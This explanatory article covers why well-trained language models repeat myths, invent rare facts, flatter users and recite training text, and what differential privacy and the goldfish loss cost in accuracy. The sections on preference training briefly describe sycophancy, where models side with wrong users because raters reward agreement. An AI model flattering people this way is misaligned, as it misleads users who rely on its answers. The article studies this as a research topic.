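# AI failures that come from learning the training objective well, and what it costs to remove them

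## What does it mean for a model to fail by estimating correctly?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A chatbot composes its answers by drawing tokens from those probabilities one after another. Developers train the model by adjusting the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs score well on a chosen quantity, the training objective. A statistician would call the trained model an estimator, since its probabilities are estimates of something unknown. During most of training, it estimates the distribution of text that people write, and later it estimates which answers people prefer.

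Many of a language model's bad outputs are estimation errors, but others can be what a good estimator should output, given its data and objective. Examples include reproducing passages of training text word for word, giving a confident birthday for a person about whom almost nothing is on record, repeating popular misconceptions, and siding with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. When such a behavior is the correct estimate, better training on the same data leaves it in place or makes it more frequent. Suppressing it makes the model a worse estimator by definition, but not necessarily a less useful one.

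### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and, at each position, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a token at 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such run from start to finish for a model family of the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by much shorter stages on selected material and long documents.

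A base model is only an estimate of the distribution of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then executive orders and facts about the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

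That further training, known as post-training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model on them with the same log loss as before, but computes it only on the answer tokens. The model now estimates the distribution of answers in the examples.

Many qualities of an answer are hard to demonstrate but easy to recognize, so the next stage works from comparisons. Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the choices:

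P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Under this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. Fitting the reward model again minimizes a log loss, this time on the raters' choices, so the reward model is an estimator too, and it estimates human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is then optimized against that estimate. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

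A program can judge answers to some tasks, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with the known answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with such a check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, says the advantage was that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the developers never had to depend on a learned reward whose noise might swamp the training signal. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the objectives of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning maximizes the summed log probability of the example answers, while reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward of the model's own answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. How often an answer occurs in the data matters only in fine-tuning.

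Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 47 days of base-model training and about 9 days of post-training. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computation used to build the most advanced models.

### What log loss favors

Write *p* for the distribution of the text and *q* for the model's distribution. The average log loss splits into two parts:

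−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, is a floor. People's next words are partly unpredictable, and no model can do anything about that. The remainder is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

It measures how far the model's distribution lies from the text's, and it is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The lowest possible log loss therefore belongs to the model whose distribution equals the data's. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. A forecaster who faces such a rule and announces anything other than their real belief must expect a worse score. (The KL divergence also serves as the penalty in RLHF, where it measures the distance from the starting model.)

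*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a measure of coverage, because a model scores well only if it gives probability to as much as possible of what occurs in the reference text. If one text in a thousand on some illness recommends a quack cure, the best *q* gives that recommendation a probability of one in a thousand, and a model that gives it zero probability has infinite loss.

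Low log loss also tends to bring calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes the usual example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer but gets only 60% of such questions right. Lowering the probability of its top answers would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They tested this by sampling many answers to each question, grouping those that meant the same thing, and comparing the largest group's share of the answers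 with how often that group was correct. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

No real model reaches the exact optimum, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a form of calibration follows from a weaker condition, which is that no simple adjustment of the model's predictions would lower the loss by much. Well-trained networks plausibly meet that condition.

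Calibration is always relative to some distribution of outcomes. A model whose probabilities match how often people write a claim is well calibrated about what people write. If people often write a claim that is false, those same probabilities are badly wrong as estimates of whether it is true.

Reinforcement learning puts no comparable pressure on a model to match frequencies. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that repeated updates shift more and more probability to an answer with even a slight advantage in reward, until the model is nearly certain of it. They trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning with log loss cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so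 the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Still, the direction of the results agrees with the theory and with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings.

### Where a bad output comes from

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, outputs 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct answer is 152,643. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses this as its example of a model that has not learned its target. Writers mostly get their multiplication right, so a model that estimated their text more closely would make fewer such errors.

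When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the same model answers that you may develop arthritis. Many people believe this and write it down, so the training distribution itself contains the false answer. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training objective favors because it has a high likelihood under the training distribution. Falsehoods without that high likelihood are non-imitative, such as the multiplication error or a mistake caused only by odd syntax in the question. Larger models fit the training text more closely, so they should make fewer errors like the multiplication one and produce more imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the models of that time. Kalai and colleagues classify repeated misconceptions as "garbage in, garbage out" and add that post-training removes some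 of them.

Training text can also lead to misleading answers without containing errors. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for his stories. Nobody would want to remove Asimov from the training data as an error, and a model that predicts text ought to connect those words. But a base model estimates what a writer would put next, while the person asking wants to know what is true and takes the prediction as advice. Changing how people use the model or what they put in the prompt can fix this failure without changing the data or improving the fit.

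Preference training has its own versions of these problems. A reward model may mispredict raters because it was trained on too few comparisons. It may also predict them very well, but the raters may like being told that they are right. A developer who then treats predicted approval as a measure of quality is again misusing a prediction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) sort such cases by the source of the reward. A unit test or proof checker that favors wrong answers is badly specified, but when a learned reward favors agreement, they regard the bias as a statistical reflection of the people who gave the feedback, which the reward model has learned correctly.

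### Unlimited data and limited data

The population optimum is the model that would score best on the training objective with unlimited data. A language model at this optimum reproduces the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis exactly as often as people write it. A reward model at its optimum likewise favors agreement exactly as much as the raters do. Ten times as much text from the same sources, or ten times as many comparisons from the same raters, would only make these estimates more precise.

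Guesses about rare facts have a different cause, which is limited data. Kalai and colleagues point out that a base model that matched its training distribution exactly would make no errors if the text contained none, but that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. A real learner may have seen an obscure person's birthday once, or never. If the birthday isn't in the data, the best estimate any learner can make from that data (the finite-sample optimum) spreads probability across the calendar, so a date sampled from it is wrong about 364 times in 365. The guessing stops once enough text gives the date.

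Memorization, like guessing, is a failure that can come from estimating correctly. Here, a model has memorized a training example if training without it would have changed the model's output. A rare example may be the only evidence a model has about part of the distribution, and relying on it then improves predictions. When there are thousands of similar examples, no single one matters much. Regurgitation, the word-for-word reproduction of a passage, only partly overlaps with memorization. A model with unlimited data would still complete a famous verse, because the rest of the verse is what follows in real text.

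Training on more data of the same kind remedies invented birthdays and dependence on single documents, but not common myths or flattery that raters reward. The developer has to fix those by changing what the model estimates or by no longer using the estimate as an answer.

### The price in the objective and the price to the user

Suppose that 70% of the texts on some question state a myth and 30% state the truth, and, for simplicity, that a model can only output one or the other. The best estimator gives the myth a probability of 0.7. Its average log loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61 nats, which is the entropy of the texts and therefore the lowest loss possible. Anyone who samples its answers gets the myth about 70% of the time, and in the many applications that always take the likeliest answer, users get the myth every time.

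Now the developer caps the myth's probability at 10%. The texts have not changed, so the loss rises to −0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9, about 1.64 nats. The increase of 1.03 nats is the KL divergence between the texts and the capped model.

| Probability given to the myth | Log loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.64 | 1.03 |
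| 1% | 3.23 | 2.62 |

The capped model does worse on the pretraining objective than a model that gives the myth 99% of the time. But a person who wants to know the truth would prefer the capped model, because the cap raises their chance of a true answer from 30% to 90%.

The excess in the last column is an increase in log loss. No experiment could show it to be absent, because log loss is defined so that any departure from the optimum worsens the score. We also learn little from its size. The cap raises the loss by a full nat on texts about this one question, but if such texts make up a millionth of all text, the average loss over all text rises by only about a millionth of a nat, too little for anyone to notice.

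A capability cost is a measured loss on tasks that people want done. Researchers call it the alignment tax when it comes from training meant to make a model safer or better behaved. The cap might cause such a loss. For example, a folklorist may want to know how widespread the myth is, and a novelist may need a character who believes it. A crude cap could make the model worse at both tasks, while a cap that applies only to direct questions of fact might not affect either. The log loss on these texts is 1.64 in both cases, so measuring the capability cost requires testing the model on the tasks themselves.

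A model can also become less capable as it fits its training data more closely. Xie and colleagues observed this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own worked solutions, which trains the model to match those solutions more closely, lowered its accuracy to 83.1%. Fine-tuning with the same objective on correct solutions that the model had generated itself raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

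## Why does a well-trained model memorize its training text?

The GSM8K result shows that fitting training data more closely can make a model worse at its task. Fitting the data too loosely also hurts performance, and the loss can be large on rare examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that when data contain many rare cases, a learner has to memorize to generalize well, that is, to perform well on new cases. Machine learning courses usually present memorization and generalization as opposites.

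### A score for memorization

Feldman's argument concerns classification, where each training example pairs an input x, such as a photo, with a label y, such as "bird". Write A for the training procedure, S for the training set and S∖i for the same set without example i. The memorization score is

mem(A, S, i) = P(h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S) − P(h(x_i) = y_i, with h trained on S∖i)

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities cover the randomness in training, such as the model's starting values. Suppose 95% of models trained with a certain photo of a penguin label it correctly, but only 20% of models trained without it do. The photo's score is the difference, 0.75. An ordinary photo of a robin might score 0.01, because the model can learn the same thing from many similar photos.

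Feldman counts an example as memorized when its score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. In expectation, the average score over a training set equals the gap between accuracy on the training examples and on new ones. So a model that gets every training example right and 75% of new ones right would have an average score of about 0.25.

### Why ignoring rare examples raises error

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many types. The class "bird" might include robins on a lawn as one type and penguins seen from behind as another. A few types are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The learner starts without the frequencies, and it cannot label a type reliably until it has trained on an example of it.

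In a training set of n examples from such a distribution, many types appear exactly once. Some of these singletons belong to types with a frequency of around 1/n, so another example will probably appear among the next n cases. Others belong to types so rare that the learner will almost certainly never see another example. Memorizing a singleton's label helps only if its type appears again, and one example is not enough to determine whether it will, so the learner has to fit the useless singletons along with the useful ones.

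In one of Feldman's examples, there are 10,000 training examples and two possible labels. Half of the probability is spread over 5,000 uncommon types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half over 50 million very rare types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The training set will then contain about 1,840 singletons (examples that are the only one of their type) from uncommon types and about 5,000 from very rare ones. Only those from uncommon types are worth memorizing, so any given singleton has a 27% chance of being worth it.

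A learner that ignores all 6,840 of these labels and guesses instead is wrong half the time on the 1,840 uncommon types, each of which makes up 1 in 10,000 future cases. Its error rises by 1,840 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or about 9 percentage points, on top of the roughly 34% that even the best learner gets wrong because it has never seen the type. Feldman puts the loss at more than 13 points for a learner that fits only half of the whole training set, as coin flips would. A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the 5,000 very rare singletons with almost no increase in error.

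The general theorem is

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. The ratio τ₁ is the frequency we should expect a type to have after seeing it exactly once in n examples. In the case above it is about 0.27/n.

Feldman also computes it for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i, as is roughly true of many real datasets. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so guessing on the singletons costs 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 points. The lowest achievable error in that case is about 15%. (Kalai and colleagues use a similar count of singletons to bound how often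 a base model invents facts.)

Not fitting singletons adds substantial error only when the data has types with frequencies near 1/n. Without such types, τ₁ is close to zero, and a learner can safely ignore its singletons even if there are many. When labels may be wrong, fitting a singleton is still the best policy if its label is more likely to be right than any other, and the error added by not fitting it is proportional to that margin. But when a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors of the same type, the learner can get the right answer from the neighbors, and fitting the wrong label can only reduce accuracy.

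Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that research in this tradition fails to distinguish valid but unusual examples from noise. In Feldman's model, the learner cannot tell them apart because it has only the count. Real examples carry other clues, and Li and colleagues describe checks that use them, such as testing whether separately trained models agree about an example. If such checks work well, a learner could memorize less noise than the theorem implies and lose little accuracy.

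### Tests on images and language

The theorem's main prediction is that memorized examples should improve accuracy on new examples of the same rare type. This can be tested, even though nobody can observe the distribution the theorem assumes. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, giving each model a random 70% of the training images. For any image, they could then compare the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

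About 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. This modest difference understates the contrast between memorized images and the rest, because the random set also included memorized images.

In a more direct test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these test images, 1,298 were paired with only one training image. On CIFAR-100, which has much smaller images, removing the training images in such pairs cut overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all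 of the overall loss. The memorized images therefore helped with hardly anything besides their own lookalikes, as the theory predicts. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same photo session, but more than 80% of the measured influences were too weak for this to be typical.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. On the reviews, removing the 30% most memorized examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The memorized reviews were also unusual. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorized negative reviews, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall.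 For example, one of these reviews praised a film's "tremendous promise" before calling it a pile of clichés.

Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if one example counted for slightly less. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, warn that these estimates often correlate poorly with the results of leaving examples out and retraining. This casts doubt on which examples Zheng and Jiang ranked as memorized, though their method did reproduce the known pattern on images. The doubt doesn't extend to the accuracy losses, which they measured by retraining models.

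In Feldman's model, a memorized example helps only with its own type. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) showed in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that it can also help with new combinations. They trained small networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols. Most of the symbols were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in the training set. The test used pairs of these characters that had never appeared together in training.

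Networks that processed each picture separately and memorized the training data had low test losses, between 0.14 and 0.18. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevented memorization, raised those losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three pictures from its first layer had losses around 23 with or without the penalty, so the benefit of memorizing depends on whether the network's design lets it combine what it has stored. Zhou and colleagues' proofs cover only linear models, but they suggest that a rare fact could be worth more to a language model than its frequency implies, because the fact can be used in many different answers.

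### What a model has to store

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) shows that an accurate learner must sometimes store details of its training examples that are irrelevant to its task. In one of the paper's tasks, each example is a list of yes-or-no features, and the learner must name the type of a new example. Each type fixes a few of the features, and coin flips decide the others. After many examples of a type, the learner can tell which features are fixed and forget the rest. After only one, any feature might be fixed, and Brown and colleagues proved that an accurate learner must then store a large share of all the features, including those decided by coin flips.

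They designed another task to resemble language modeling. Each type has its own random string of bits. A training example gives the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must later predict the next bit after a different beginning. Since the question can fall anywhere, any stored bit may turn out to be the answer. In the version without noise, a learner whose error on a singleton is within ε of the best possible must keep at least this share of the example's bits on average:

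1 − h(2ε), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If ε is one percentage point, the share is 86%.

These results hold for any training algorithm and any kind of model. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for other problems in which only one training example is relevant. But Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that the types are independent, which they call a significant simplification of real language. Once the training set includes many examples of each type, a model also needs to store less, so a far smaller one can be just as accurate.

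The theorems prove that the model contains the information, but not that anyone can extract it. Brown and colleagues tested extraction on small classifiers trained on artificial data, where simple attacks recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons.

### From storing to reciting

The long-tail argument explains why a good model would store a chemist's birthday learned from a single web page, but it does not directly explain why the model would recite the page. The model can answer a question about the birthday without repeating any of the page's sentences.

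Pretraining narrows this gap because log loss applies to every token. Each token is in effect a label, so a phone number at the bottom of a page counts as much as any other string of equal length and difficulty. Usynin and colleagues note that the memorization score also applies to generative models if one replaces label accuracy with a measure of performance on the example itself, such as the probability the model gives to a passage.

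A common test for recitation, used in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), gives a model the first k tokens of a training passage and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the next k tokens exactly. This test and Feldman's score can disagree, as they would on a famous verse. *Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the recitation of duplicated passages separately from the recollection of rare ones.

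Models are much more likely to recite text that is repeated in their training data. Many web pages contain the same license terms, advertisements and quotations, so after the first line of a standard license, the best prediction is the second line. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let several models generate text freely and counted how often training passages appeared. A passage that occurred 10 times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, whereas a calibrated model would have produced it 10 times as often.

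The models produced passages from the training data less often than the data contained them. The gap was largest for passages that occurred once and smallest for heavily repeated text. Favoring likelier tokens during generation, as many applications do, increased the copying.

Larger models copy more of their training text. Kandpal and colleagues compared models with 117 million and 345 million parameters that had nearly identical training. The larger one reproduced more training text, regardless of how often that text was repeated in the data. They attribute this to the larger model's lower loss on the training data. Copying also increased with more passes over the data, roughly tripling when the number of passes doubled.

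Some of that copying is overfitting. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models repeatedly on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models learned to complete the invented documents word for word, but their completion rate on similar documents held out of training stayed near zero. As training continued, the loss on the held-out documents first fell, then rose while the models kept getting better at reciting the training documents.

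Only part of regurgitation comes from estimating correctly. A model that reproduces a page because it was trained on that page too many times is a worse estimator than it could have been.

### How often models copy

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary writing tasks to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They checked the models' answers against 10 terabytes of web text, since the companies do not disclose their training data. Between 7% and 15% of the models' text, depending on the model, was in strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. Real conversations from two public collections gave similar rates.

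Fifty characters is only about ten words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of answers containing a 100-character match and about 0.01% containing a 1,000-character match. People writing on the same tasks copied less, except for some film reviewers who had plainly plagiarized. Memorization of the training data also contributed to the overlap. News articles about events before a model's training cutoff overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events.

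In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used three base models with published training data, so they could search that data directly. They counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with it, a stricter standard of roughly 150 to 200 characters. Matches of that length are rarely accidental. In a test they cite from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a model completed 0.74% of training passages with the exact next 50 tokens, but only 0.02% of passages from outside its training data.

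| What the model received | Outputs with a copied span of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Across four combinations of model and training data, prompting a model with the start of a real document produced several times as much copying as prompting it with natural sentences. Even then, the model gave the document's true continuation only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time, and most of the copied text came from other documents.

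The high figure without a prompt comes from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, whose longest copied passages were mainly coding exercises and other code. Earlier research had also found licenses and code in the unprompted output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. But repetition does not explain all the copying. Barmina and colleagues found that 6.6% of the unprompted outputs of Comma, a smaller model, contained a long copied span that occurs only once in its training data.

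People don't normally send a model an empty prompt, so the rows for natural sentences are a better guide to ordinary use. They are still an imperfect guide, because the study did not test chat models and post-training could raise or lower the rates. Aerni and colleagues did test chat models, but those models date from 2024.

### Why copying counts as a failure

Copying a license harms no one, but training data also contain phone numbers, private addresses and whole books. Brown and colleagues point out that an accurate learner most needs to memorize unique cases from small groups, which are also the examples most likely to be sensitive. Memorization raises a copyright problem too, since researchers have extracted copyrighted books from language models, and a user may publish a copied passage believing it is new.

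European Union law requires providers to protect personal data and to assess the risk of copyright infringement. Parties to lawsuits now frequently cite research on memorization, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* warns that their claims sometimes go beyond the evidence. Showing that a model memorized a text requires both matching output and a method that rules out other explanations for the match.

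Average rates of regurgitation are of limited use in such disputes. OpenAI argued in 2024 that regurgitation is rare and that people who extract text with adversarial prompts violate its terms of use. The rates for long passages are indeed low in ordinary use, but Barmina and colleagues caution that a low rate is not evidence that any given document is safe.

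## What does a model lose when memorized text is removed?

Developers can try to reduce copying by removing repeated text from the data before training, or by intervening during training, after training, or as the model writes an answer. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. But deduplication doesn't address passages that occur only once, and it removes repetitions from which a model might have learned something useful. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the training itself.

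### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ B) + δ

A small ε means the example has little effect on the model, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Differential privacy therefore caps Feldman's memorization score for every example. Suppose a chemist's birthday appears in only one example, and models trained without that example name the right date 1 time in 365. With ε = 2, models trained with it can name the date at most e² (about 7.4) times as often, or about 2% of the time.

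Ordinary training averages the gradients of the examples in each batch. A gradient indicates how to change the weights to lower the loss. The standard method for private training first shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single example can change the weights much, and then adds random noise to hide each example's remaining influence. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise but require more computation.

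Google used this method to pretrain VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences. The developers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of roughly a million training passages, and it never produced the next 50, even with small differences. The earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, all copied training text at a detectable rate.

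The benchmark scores were much lower than those of a recent non-private model of the same size, and closer to those of GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

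TriviaQA, which depends most on stored facts, shows the largest relative loss. The other three tests are multiple-choice, so guessing raises their scores. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's different training data and newer training recipe rather than from privacy.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) also compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training data but about twice as many parameters. The researchers had each model write encyclopedia articles, then used another language model to split the articles into claims and check each one against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 and 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the Wikipedia articles in the test and VaultGemma's probably included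 them.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the blog post announcing VaultGemma that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The privacy guarantee therefore limits learning from examples that appear only once, which an accurate learner has to fit according to the long-tail theory. It also protects repeated text less, because the developers counted each copy of a document as a separate example, and some documents appeared up to seven times.

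Ramesh and colleagues tested how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model could learn a fact that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or lower, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass (900 times in total). These thresholds don't carry over directly to large-scale training. VaultGemma has a stricter privacy guarantee and still answers some trivia questions, probably because its very large batches reduce the effect of the noise.

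Private training also makes models state more falsehoods, because a model that has failed to learn a fact usually states a wrong one instead of saying nothing. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, on articles that included AI products released after its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims on these AI topics were correct. The share was 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had learned nothing measurable about the new topics. The difference between no privacy and ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, but it was on science articles. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce what the model already knew from ordinary pretraining.

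On many science topics, the privately tuned model got fewer facts right than the non-private model, but log loss did not show this drop in accuracy. The privately tuned model had lower perplexity on those topics, where perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a less drastic method, the goldfish loss. The model still processes all the text, but the loss skips a fraction 1/k of the tokens, with k usually 3 or 4, so the model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from what it has learned about language in general, and one wrong prediction makes its output diverge from the original.

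Small chances of error add up over a long passage. Suppose a model has memorized a text and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999. Its chance of reproducing 256 tokens without a mistake is 0.999^256, or about 77%. If the training loss skipped a third of the tokens and the model gives those tokens a probability of 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%. The chance for 16 tokens is still 75%, so the model can usually reproduce short phrases.

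The loss has to skip the same tokens each time a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore use the 13 preceding tokens to determine whether to skip the next one. The loss then skips the same tokens in an article republished on another site, even if the headline and advertisements around it differ.

In the harshest test of the goldfish loss, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In another test, 1.1-billion-parameter models were trained from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. With k at 3 or 4, the models reproduced these passages about as poorly as a model that had never seen them, and their benchmark scores showed no systematic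 drop.

The goldfish models trained less efficiently. After training on the same amount of text, they had a higher loss on new text than the ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model's loss once the same number of tokens had counted toward the training loss, which for k = 4 required about a third more text.

Later tests extended the result to larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that had seen passages 128 times reproduced most of them almost perfectly, with overlap scores above 0.95 out of 1. Models trained with a goldfish loss that skipped only 2% of tokens stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on other tasks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used a version that skips half of the tokens to continue training models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Exact copying fell to about the level for text left out of the continued training.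 It rose slightly in the larger model, possibly because that model had already memorized the skipped tokens during its original pretraining.

The goldfish loss prevents recitation but does not remove all trace of the text. In the test with 100 articles, the matching fragments in the model's output were still about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles. Tests for whether a text was in the training data also worked almost as well as before.

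The method could also prevent a model from learning some rare facts. If a fact appears in only one sentence and its key word falls on a skipped token, the model is never trained to predict that word. Hans and colleagues warn that if the seven preceding tokens alone determined which tokens were skipped, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power". A model is more likely to learn a fact that is stated in several ways, because different tokens are skipped in each wording. The benchmarks in these studies probably test few facts that appear in only one training sentence, so their scores would barely reflect such a loss.

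### Neurons set aside for memorization

Another approach is to let the model memorize text in neurons that the developer can delete afterward. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried dividing the neurons in each layer into two groups, so that repeated passages changed only the memorization neurons and all other text changed only the general ones.

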